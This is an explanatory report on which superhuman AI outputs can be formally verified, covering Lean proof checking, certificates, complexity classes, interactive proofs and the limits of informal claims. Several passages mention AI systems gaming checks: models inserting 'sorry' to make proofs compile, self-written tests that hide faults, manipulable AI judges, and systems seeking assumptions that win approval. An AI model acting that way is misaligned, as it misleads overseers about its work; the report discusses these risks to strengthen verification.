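# Which kinds of superhuman AI output can be formally verified

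## What it means to verify an AI's output formally

Formal verification proves that a piece of work meets a precisely stated requirement in every case to which the requirement applies. A machine checks each step of the proof. Engineers use the method on programs and chips, and mathematicians use it to check their own proofs. For most of its history it was a laborious specialty, because people had to write the machine-checked proofs themselves. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, says this changed with the AI models of late 2025, which were skilled enough at formal proof to make projects that once took great effort look feasible. The method can also be used on some AI outputs, which include proofs, programs, plans and predictions. For those outputs, a machine can settle whether they are right even when no person can follow how the AI system arrived at them.

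For example, suppose an AI system reports that 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The system gives the factors as 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check the claim by multiplying them, which by hand takes 108 one-digit multiplications and a long addition. If the product equals 2^67 − 1, the claim is true, whether the system found the factors by a new method or looked them up.

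It could have looked up the factors, which mathematicians have known for more than a century. Cole (1903) described his search for them in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*. He first sifted the natural numbers up to sixteen million and found no factor. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2^67 − 1, because x² − y² equals (x − y)(x + y), and used remainders on division by small numbers to rule out most candidates for x. This left x = 381,015,982,504, with y = 380,822,274,783. The Mathematical Association of America retells E. T. Bell's story that the work took Cole "three years of Sundays". Presenting the result took much less time. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, Cole walked to the board at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, worked out 2^67 − 1, multiplied the two factors on another board and sat down without having spoken.

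### The five parts of a formal check

Checking the factors involves five parts, and checks on much larger outputs have the same ones.

| Part | What it is | In the example | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | A statement in a formal language of what the output must satisfy | There are whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, with a × b = 2^67 − 1 | Whoever wants the answer, or a library that experts have vetted |
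| Output | What the AI system delivers | The answer "composite" | The AI system |
| Certificate | Data that lets a simple procedure confirm the claim without redoing the search | The two factors | The AI system |
| Checker | The program that accepts or rejects the certificate by fixed rules | A routine that multiplies and compares | Someone independent of the AI system |
| Trusted base | Everything that must be right for acceptance to mean what people take it to mean | The routine, the machine that runs it, the rules of arithmetic and the specification | The people who rely on the result, who choose it or inherit it |

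Before Cole, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had announced that his calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite. As Cole explains, Lucas had a brilliant method for deciding whether a number is prime, but it does not produce factors. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1, but R. E. Powers found in 1911 that 2^89 − 1 is prime. Because Lucas gave no factors to serve as a certificate for either claim, a reader could not have told which was correct without redoing the work.

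A certificate also confirms only the claim it comes with. The multiplication shows that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but not that its two factors are prime. Both are prime, though verifying this requires a further certificate for each.

A multiplication routine is about as simple as a checker can be. Claims with more structure call for a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs so that a small core can check each step. Lean is the proof assistant AI developers use most for mathematics. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe Lean proofs as certificates in the table's sense. One example is the statement that 3 is odd, which the notes define to mean that some k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1. The proof consists of the value k = 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 · 1 + 1. Similarly, a Lean proof that 2^67 − 1 is composite can consist of two factors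 and a proof that their product is 2^67 − 1.

Proofs of deep theorems are vastly longer, but Lean's core, the kernel, does the same kind of work on them. The reference version of the kernel runs to about 8,000 lines of code. Whatever looked for the proof, whether a person or a language model, stays outside the kernel, and Freer and Subramanian count all of it as "untrusted search". (A certificate need not be a fixed file, either: in an interactive proof the prover has to answer the checker's challenges as they come.)

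An error in the trusted base can make a check go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the multiplication routine uses ordinary floating-point numbers, which hold about sixteen significant digits. The number 2^67 − 1 has twenty-one digits, so the routine will round it to 2^67 and then accept 2 and 2^66 as its factors, even though 2^67 − 1 is odd. Lean users guard against such faults by running several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. Even the strictest procedure in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still depends on assumptions, for example that Lean's logic is sound and that no single bug affects all the checkers.

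The specification is also part of the trusted base. A checker works from the specification alone, so a person has to judge whether it matches what its writer meant. Without the words "both greater than 1", the checker would accept the pair 1 and 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, and it would accept a similar pair for any prime. Freer and Subramanian call this danger specification risk, and it applies to program specifications as much as to theorems. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, unless the statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, whose maintainers have already vetted it.

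### Outputs, systems and tests

Multiplying the factors verifies one output, not the AI system that produced it. Verifying the system would require proving something about its behaviour in general, for instance that every number it calls composite is composite. A system that was right about 2^67 − 1 may still call 2^61 − 1 composite, although Cole confirmed by his own computation that this number is prime. Since no valid factors exist, the checker will reject any pair the system sends. This protects the user from the error but doesn't make the system more reliable. This report is about verifying outputs.

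Because the check does not depend on the system, people can use it on systems they have little reason to trust. Freer and Subramanian say that the search can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, as long as the kernel accepts the result. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) had AI systems write proofs about cryptographic code. They say that the Lean kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness".

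That is true when the kernel checks a proof and a statement that haven't been tampered with, and ensuring this takes some care. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. One reason for caution is that building a Lean project runs code from the project, which can do anything on the user's machine, including interfere with the check. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends writing the theorem statement separately in a trusted environment, building the proof in a sandbox, and checking an exported copy outside it. Care is needed even when a language model doesn't intend to deceive. Freer and Subramanian warn that models will find workarounds to get code to compile, such as using the keyword `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing part of a proof. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem exposes the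 gap.

Testing is a third activity, which people often mistake for verification. A tester tries an output on chosen cases and looks at the results. Cole's fruitless first search was in effect a test of the claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime. The claim passed because he searched only up to sixteen million, and the smallest factor is about twelve times that limit. Donaldson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

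A proof also covers the cases that nobody tested. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes an AI system that converted zlib, a compression library, into the Lean language, got it through the test suite, and then proved the code correct "for every possible input". Testing is still useful where proofs are impractical. Donaldson turned to it because it found real bugs in programs of millions of lines, a size at which formal methods had struggled.

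Tests are weaker evidence when the AI system that wrote the program also wrote the tests, since one misreading of the request can produce both a faulty program and tests that miss the fault. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) gave three language models ten programming tasks, each with a deliberate conflict among its rules, so that no program could obey them all. Every program therefore violated the request, yet each passed all of its own tests, which numbered between 18 and 745 per suite. A user who looked only at whether the tests passed would have approved every program.

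### Output that no one can judge by reading

People mostly judge expert work by reading it, as referees do with papers and programmers do with each other's code. Reading is also the obvious way to start overseeing AI systems, which means judging and correcting their work. It works as long as the reader can follow each step and would notice a bad one. This is already difficult in human mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in the field, since no researcher can personally verify every result.

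The condition fails when the producer is stronger than the judge. The work may be too long for the judge to read, like the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that proof a day after its release. Or the work may be short but contain an error too subtle for the judge to notice. A second AI system could do the judging instead, but Shashank points to research in which language models acting as judges favoured their own writing and could be manipulated by the text under review.

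A check by fixed rules does not depend on the judge's ability. A child who has learned long multiplication can confirm Cole's factors, even if they came from a machine better at number theory than any mathematician. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* defends using one computer to check another against the objection that this is circular. It argues that Lean's checker is a different kind of program from a language model, literal rather than statistical, and that it exists in several versions which are unlikely to share a bug.

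The producer's strength still matters, but only for the trusted base, because a system that is good at finding proofs may also be good at finding flaws in a checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside Lean's kernel, since patched, that made a nonsense proof look accepted. The security firm came across it while trying out an AI model on code review. The Lean Language Reference lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for its strictest procedure.

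### Being convinced and understanding why

The multiplication proves that 2^67 − 1 is composite but doesn't explain why. Number theory provides a small part of the explanation. Cole notes that every factor of 2^p − 1, where p is prime, is one more than a multiple of p, and 193,707,721 is 67 × 2,891,160 + 1. This limits what the factors can be, but neither this rule nor the product explains why the exponent 67 gives a composite number when 61 gives a prime.

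People can also verify or present a whole proof before they fully understand it. Fields Medalist Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and Lean (2026) recounts how a team under Johan Commelin verified and even simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it. Levent Alpöge, who found the Riemann proof with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

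For many purposes, it is enough to be convinced that a theorem is true. Freer and Subramanian note that anyone can build on a theorem in Mathlib without following its proof, because Lean checks that they apply it correctly. A checker's verdict is much less useful to a mathematician who wants to know what else an idea might prove. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a community effort to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Claude agents produced a complete version, 13 million lines long, in eleven days. Buzzard compiled it himself and, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

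## Which claims can have a certificate

Cole could settle his claim with two numbers, but many kinds of claim can't be settled so easily. Suppose a hospital ward asks an AI system for next week's rota. The system might report that its rota obeys all the ward's rules, that no rota could obey them with fewer nurses, that the rota will reduce sick leave, or that it is fair to the staff. A machine can check the first claim in a moment. The second may need a very long proof, and no proof can settle the third or the fourth.

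Four conditions separate these cases. The list is not a standard one, though logicians and complexity theorists have studied most of what it contains.

1. The claim has a fixed formal meaning. Someone has written it as a specification, and definitions and axioms alone determine whether it is true.
2. A certificate for the claim exists.
3. A person or an AI system can find the certificate.
4. A checker can check it at a cost the user can bear.

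A stronger AI system helps mainly by finding certificates. It may find some that no mathematician could, and sometimes shorter ones that take less computation to check. But it can't find a certificate that doesn't exist, and it can't make a vague claim precise without choosing a meaning for the user.

### Claims that an example settles

"Some rota obeys the rules" is a witness claim, meaning a claim that something with a checkable property exists, so one example proves it. Suppose a hospital ward runs three shifts a day, each shift needs two of its ten nurses, and no nurse may work more than five shifts a week. There are 45 possible pairs for each of the week's 21 shifts, which makes about 5 × 10^34 possible rotas, but a program can check any one of them by going through its 42 names and counting each nurse's shifts.

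The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth is much faster, because each small addition to the question multiplies the work. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate.

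Every question in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved at the end of November 2026. If the two classes were equal, finding a short certificate would never be much harder than checking one, by the rough standard of polynomial time. Most researchers expect the classes to differ.

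"This theorem has a proof of at most a million lines" is also a witness claim. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, before anyone had defined the classes, the logician Kurt Gödel considered a machine that could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps. He wrote that mathematicians could then leave yes-or-no questions entirely to the machine, as recounted in 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

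Nobody has shown that such a machine is possible, and AI systems find proofs without being one. P versus NP concerns the hardest questions of each size, so even a solution would not show whether an AI system will find the proof of a particular theorem. Freer and Subramanian make the related point that, in Lean, a proof may exist that no automated search will find.

Checking is now fast enough that mathematical proofs rarely fail the fourth condition. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that even the Riemann proof took only a day to certify.

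### Claims about every case

Suppose the ward lowers the limit from five shifts a week to four. The week has 42 places to fill, and ten nurses working four shifts each can fill only 40, so no rota obeys the rules. This is a universal claim about every possible rota, yet one multiplication and one comparison prove it.

That worked because the numbers happened to allow a counting argument. If the ward adds rules about qualifications, rest days and holidays, there may be no such shortcut, and the only known proof of impossibility may be the record of an enormous search. (Linear-programming duality provides short proofs for one large family of optimization problems, and computers have produced very long ones for some others.)

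The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Whether NP and coNP are the same is also an open problem, and *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975) reported the conjecture that they differ. If they do, then for some kinds of problem a program can quickly check any solution, but no proof system has a short proof for every unsolvable case. Even a superhuman AI system could not produce the missing short proofs, because they would not exist.

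It is less clear than it was how long the proofs must be. Much of the theory uses a problem called 3-SAT as its benchmark. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "this or that or the other". Researchers can translate rota problems into it. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI claimed one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, and that OpenAI had checked the refutation in Lean but outside experts had not yet reviewed it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the model's algorithm counts the solutions exactly in less than exponential time.

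If the result holds up, a complete record of a run in which the algorithm counts zero solutions, together with a proof that the algorithm is correct, would certify that no solution exists. The record's length would grow more slowly than exponentially but could still grow faster than any polynomial, so the question of whether NP equals coNP would remain open.

### A short certificate for every prime

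Pratt showed that every prime p has a short certificate. The certificate turns a universal claim, that no whole number between 1 and p divides p, into a witness claim that can be checked without a long search.

For the prime 7, the certificate is the number 3 together with the prime factors of 6, which are 2 and 3. The checker divides 6 by each of these factors to get the exponents 3 and 2. It then confirms that 3^6 = 729 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, while 3^3 = 27 leaves 6 and 3^2 = 9 leaves 2.

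This proves that 7 is prime. The first power of 3 to leave remainder 1 must have an exponent that divides 6. If that exponent were smaller than 6, it would divide 3 or 2, so 3^3 or 3^2 would also leave remainder 1, and neither does. The powers of 3 therefore go through six different remainders before they repeat: 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. These are all the numbers from 1 to 6, so each of those numbers has a power that leaves remainder 1. A number that shares a factor greater than 1 with 7 could not have such a power, because the factor would divide every remainder. Hence no number from 2 to 6 divides 7.

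The checker also has to know that 2 and 3 are prime. For a larger prime p, the certificate therefore includes certificates for the prime factors of p − 1, then for the factors those depend on, and so on down to 2. Pratt proved that the full certificate needs at most about 4 log₂ p lines. That limit is roughly 110 lines for the smaller of Cole's two factors, 158 for the larger, and 244 for 2^61 − 1. Checking 2^61 − 1 by trying every possible divisor up to its square root would instead require testing about 1.5 billion numbers.

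These certificates are short but can be hard to find, because writing one requires factoring p − 1. Pratt remarked that primes were almost the only set known to have short proofs of both membership and non-membership but no known easy way to find them. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primality, so a prime no longer needs a separate certificate, although according to Wikipedia, checking a Pratt certificate takes less computation in practice. *Pratt Certificate*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, gives a machine-checked proof that a number has such a certificate exactly when it is prime.

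### True claims with no proof

A ward has a finite number of possible rotas, so an exhaustive search would settle any universal claim about them, given enough time. An exhaustive search is impossible when a claim covers infinitely many cases. For example, if a polynomial equation in several unknowns has a solution in whole numbers, that solution is a certificate, and a systematic search will eventually find it. If the equation has no such solution, the search never ends, and only a proof can show that none exists.

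Gödel showed in 1931 that a proof may not exist. His first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognize. Every such system has arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Later work showed that for each such system, there is a polynomial equation that has no whole-number solution, but the system cannot prove this.

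Gödel's second theorem gives an example that matters for proof checkers. "No proof in this system ends in a contradiction" is a universal claim about proofs, and a consistent system of the kind the theorem covers cannot prove it about itself. This applies to Lean, which is one reason its users have to trust that its logic is sound. They could prove the soundness in a stronger system, but would then have to trust that system.

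So the second condition depends on the chosen axioms. Stronger axioms make more claims provable but always leave others unprovable. In practice, the biggest problem may be that failure is uninformative. When an AI system fails to find a proof, the claim may be false, unprovable from those axioms, or merely hard to prove, and there is no general method for determining which.

### One program and all programs

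Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a single method that decides, for every program, whether the program behaves as required. It is sometimes misread as showing that nobody can verify software. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) sets out the theorem's two conditions. The property must be semantic, meaning that it depends only on what the program outputs for each input and not on how the code is written. It must also be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and some don't.

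No method can decide, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly. Such a method could also be used to find out whether any program A stops on a given input. We would write a new program that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then sorts whatever list the user has supplied. This new program sorts every list correctly if A stops, but never starts sorting if A runs forever, so deciding whether it sorts correctly would reveal whether A stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for all programs and inputs, whether the program stops.

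None of this prevents a proof that one particular sorting program is correct. Its author can show that each pass leaves the list closer to sorted and that the passes must end, and Lean can check the proof. The compression code from the previous section came with a proof of this kind. A user can accept only programs that come with such a proof, but will then reject some correct programs whose authors, human or AI, could not find one.

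Agarwal describes this trade-off as a choice among three properties. A verification method can be sound (it never approves a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time), but it cannot be all three. Requiring proofs keeps soundness and tractability but gives up completeness. Agarwal is writing about whole AI systems, and adds that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem because they cannot carry out arbitrary computations. Exact verification of these models is possible in principle but NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

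A second argument in the same paper is weaker, and its weakness helps explain why proofs about particular programs succeed. Agarwal imagines classifiers that output 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds some threshold, and counts a classifier as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A classifier with threshold 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between those two values. Agarwal concludes that no finite set of queries can reliably separate aligned classifiers from misaligned ones. This is correct if the verifier can only try inputs, but a verifier who can read the code can look up the threshold.

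### Asking the prover questions

So far a certificate has been a finished document. MIT's *The Sum-Check Protocol* observes that proofs had kept roughly this form since Euclid, as lists of statements derived from axioms by rules. In the mid-1980s computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a verifier with modest computing power asks a powerful prover random questions. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) motivates these proofs with the example of someone who hands a computation to a platform they don't trust and wants to know that the result is right.

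The sum-check protocol is the standard example. Let g(x, y) = xy + x + 3, and suppose the prover claims to know the sum of g over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 3, 3, 4 and 5, so the true sum is 15. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 count.

An honest prover first sums g over the values of y, keeping x as a variable, which gives (x + 3) + (2x + 3) = 3x + 6. After the verifier picks a value for x, the prover substitutes it into g and keeps y as a variable. The table shows the steps for this prover and for a dishonest one who claims that the sum is 16.

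| Step | Honest prover, claiming 15 | Dishonest prover, claiming 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prover's first message | 3x + 6 | 4x + 6 |
| Verifier adds its values at x = 0 and x = 1 | 6 + 9 = 15, as claimed | 6 + 10 = 16, as claimed |
| Verifier picks x = 5 at random | The message gives 21 | The message gives 26 |
| Prover's second message | 5y + 8 | 10y + 8 |
| Verifier adds its values at y = 0 and y = 1 | 8 + 13 = 21, as needed | 8 + 18 = 26, as needed |
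| Verifier picks y = 10 at random | The message gives 58 | The message gives 108, which is 7 modulo 101 |
| Verifier computes g(5, 10) = 58 without help | 58 matches, so the verifier accepts | 7 does not match, so the verifier rejects |

The dishonest prover can pass every check except the last. Its first message, 4x + 6, must differ from the true polynomial, 3x + 6, and the two agree only at x = 0. After any other challenge, the prover has to defend a new false claim. More generally, Katz notes in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. The verifier rejects any message whose degree is too high, because such a polynomial could agree with the true one at many more points.

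According to lecture notes from Georgetown University, the chance that a lie succeeds is at most the number of variables times the degree of g, divided by the size of the number system. Here that bound is 4/101, or about 4 percent, and replacing 101 with a large enough prime can bring it below one in 2^60. The bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so the method is attractive for checking a machine far more capable than the verifier. The prover must not learn a challenge before sending the message that the challenge tests.

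The verifier saves no work with two variables, but with a hundred, the sum has 2^100 terms, and the protocol lets the verifier check it in a hundred short rounds with one evaluation of g. The prover still has to do the full computation.

Building on the sum-check protocol, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can verify the answer to any question a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the program needs exponential time. This result is known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes questions about who wins many kinds of game, and researchers believe it is much larger than NP. According to the Georgetown notes, interaction and randomness both seem necessary. Randomness without interaction probably adds little. If the verifier's questions were not random, the prover could predict them all and write out the conversation in advance, which would be an ordinary NP certificate.

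Answers to counting questions can also have certificates, including some questions with no efficient solution. The permanent of a matrix is defined like the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes two proofs, released by Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in November 2026, that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it. Lean accepted Anthropic's proof, though NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying that no human mathematician had checked it. If the result is correct, the permanent has no efficient formula, but a verifier can still confirm its value for a given matrix by questioning a prover.

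Random checks also help with proofs that are written down in advance. A prover can rewrite any NP certificate in a somewhat longer form that a checker can test by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. This result is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, anything the prover writes fails each test with probability at least one half, so the chance of it passing twenty independent tests is less than one in a million.

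This works only if the prover cannot alter the text after learning which bits the checker will read. Practical systems ensure this with cryptography. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces this line of work up to present-day proof systems. According to ZKProof (2020), combining sum-check with cryptographic commitments makes the proof of an NP claim shorter than its certificate, which sum-check alone does not do. The guarantee then holds only against provers that cannot break the cryptography, so it is weaker when the prover is a superhuman AI system.

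### Where informal claims drop out

In the protocol's last step, the verifier computes g(5, 10) itself. The earlier steps only check that the prover's claims are consistent with each other. If the verifier relied on the prover for the value of g(5, 10), the dishonest prover in the table would answer 7, and the verifier would accept the false claim.

An informal claim leaves the verifier in the same position. Suppose the four numbers were fairness scores for four rotas, with x standing for one of two weekday plans and y for one of two weekend plans. A panel of nurses could score each rota, but the point (5, 10) is not a rota, so the panel can't score it. The verifier could fit a polynomial to the panel's scores, but only after collecting all of them, which is the work the protocol was supposed to save. Without a formula for fairness, the verifier has nothing to check the prover's messages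 against.

The claim about sick leave fails the first condition for another reason. The ward could state it precisely, for example as "staff will report fewer hours of sickness in March than in February". But it is an empirical claim, and no definitions or axioms determine how many nurses fall ill in March. Before March there is nothing to put in a certificate. Afterwards the AI system could supply the attendance records, and a checker could confirm that the totals are right. It could not confirm that the records are true, however long the file was.

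"The rota is fair" is an evaluative claim, and people can agree on every fact about the rota and still dispute it. The ward might define a fair rota as one in which no two nurses' totals differ by more than one shift. A program can easily check that this rota qualifies, because eight nurses work four shifts and two work five. But the check doesn't settle whether such totals are fair to a nurse who gets all the nights, which is still an evaluative question.

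### Adding axioms

Any claim can trivially meet the first condition if someone supplies suitable axioms. A Lean user can declare as an axiom that the rota will reduce sick leave, and the kernel will then accept a one-line proof of it. But this only moves the claim from the theorem into the trusted base, where a person still has to judge it. Freer and Subramanian explain that a clean proof in Lean depends on at most three standard axioms, so the one about sick leave would be easy to spot in the list of axioms the proof uses.

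More serious versions of the objection use general axioms. An AI system might assume that nurses fall ill less often when they have eleven hours' rest between shifts, and prove that its rota provides that rest. The proof is useful because Lean checks the reasoning from rest to sick leave, so the ward manager can concentrate on whether the assumption is true. But Lean has certified only that sick leave will fall if the assumption holds. A system optimizing for approval can also search for assumptions that get its rota approved, and a more capable system is likely to find ones that sound more plausible.

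It is fair to hold the ward's assumptions to a higher standard than mathematical axioms, even though neither can be proved. A theorem in Lean is a claim about what follows from its axioms and definitions, so someone who accepts those has nothing further to inspect. An assumption about sick leave is a claim about the nurses, and it can be false even if everyone accepts it. The standard axioms have also had far more scrutiny. Mathlib held 266,437 theorems when Freer lectured in March 2026, and a contradiction in axioms used so widely would have had many chances to surface.

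Axioms written for a single case get no such exposure, and axioms about values are especially likely to contradict one another. Suppose that under one axiom a rota is fair only if everyone works the same number of nights, under another it is fair only if parents of young children work fewer, and under a third the ward's present rota is fair. If the ward employs both parents of young children and other nurses, the three axioms cannot all be true. In Lean's logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the checker would accept both a proof that the AI system's rota is fair and a proof that it is not.

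## Mathematics

AI outputs meet all four conditions most often in mathematics. Mathematicians already state their claims so that definitions and axioms alone decide them, and a complete proof is a certificate. For a long time the obstacle was the labour of writing machine-readable proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* discusses the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. After four years of review, a panel of twelve referees would say only that it was 99 percent sure the proof was correct. In January 2003 Hales announced a project to have a machine check the proof, and he finished it in August 2014.

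The Riemann proof took a day to check, because it was already written in Lean when its author released it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type `Nat`, for natural number, much as it would in other programming languages. What is unusual is that statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression, or term, of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Here is a complete theorem:

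```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

In the first line, p and q are any two statements, h is a proof of "p and q", and the conclusion to be proved is "q and p". The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a proof of p paired with a proof of q. So `h.2` is a proof of q, `h.1` is a proof of p, and pairing them in that order proves "q and p". If someone writes `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, Lean rejects the theorem because there is a proof of p where a proof of q is required.

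A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Likewise, a proof that every number n has some property is a function that takes n and returns a proof that n has it. A finite term can therefore prove a claim about infinitely many numbers. Lean checks from the function's definition that the result will always have the right type, without running the function on each number.

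People and AI systems rarely write these terms out in full. Xataka explains that a large program in Lean, called the elaborator, translates shortcuts into a minimal formal language, and the small kernel checks the translation step by step. In the example above, the elaborator turns the angle brackets into `And.intro h.2 h.1`, which names the rule for joining two proofs. Some shortcuts stand for much more. The Lean website displays a proof of Euler's four-square identity, an equation in eight unknowns, that consists of the single word `grind`. This command starts an automatic search, which has to produce a term for the kernel to check. If a bug in `grind` leads to a wrong term, the kernel rejects it.

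### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns a complex number. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the value is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and the function extends in only one natural way to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to some limit can differ from its expected value.

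Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of this function to Mathlib, together with a formal statement of the hypothesis:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

A proof of this statement is a function with four inputs: a complex number s, a proof that zeta is zero at s, a proof that s is not one of the trivial zeros, and a proof that s is not 1. It returns a proof that the real part of s is 1/2. The last input is there because a Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives zeta an arbitrary-looking value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. According to a comment next to the definition, constructing a term of this type is worth a million dollars, the prize the Clay Mathematics Institute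 offers for a proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean library that contains such a term. The library has 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. He published only a four-page note with it, and no conventional proof.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarizes the note. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this technique with a series of linked transformations, and he credits Claude with determining how many the proof needs. He warns that his description of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

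The note also claims a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original claim to the zeros of every Dirichlet L-function. These functions include zeta, and mathematicians use them to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Proving the generalized hypothesis therefore proves the original too. The joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities certifies only the original, but there is other evidence for the generalized version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks, and ENTER.CO reports from it that all five of the library's main theorems depend only on the standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also published an independent check of both results. There is little reason to doubt the generalized proof, but anyone who relies on it should read its formal statement and not assume that the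 communities vouched for it.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. A "no" to any of the first three, or a "yes" to the last, could make an accepted proof worthless.

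**Is the statement right?** It is easy to write a statement that looks like the Riemann hypothesis but is far easier to prove. Suppose someone adds the condition `1 < s.re` to the definition above, so that it covers only zeros with real part greater than 1. Zeta has no zeros there, so the new statement is trivially true, and the kernel would accept a short proof of it. Alpöge avoided this problem by proving the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. That statement was also published before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

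Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export file, a raw listing of every statement and term that is more than 61.5 billion bytes long. ENTER.CO reports that one of them rebuilt it on a machine with no network connection, and that the export matched the original byte for byte. The matching exports show that everyone was checking the same proof, and that it didn't depend on something peculiar to Alpöge's computer.

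Lean lets users define their own names and notation, so the kernel may check a different statement from the one a theorem appears to make. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, `comparator` and a comparison mode of the checker `con-leche`, then confirmed that the library's theorem is identical to the statement in that file. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a similar tool that compares submitted Lean code with a specification and guards against added axioms and tampering with the Lean environment.

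The Riemann proof adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones. The axiom `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one. `Quot.sound` lets users treat different objects as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction. Most of Mathlib depends on these axioms too, so Lean's users already trust them.

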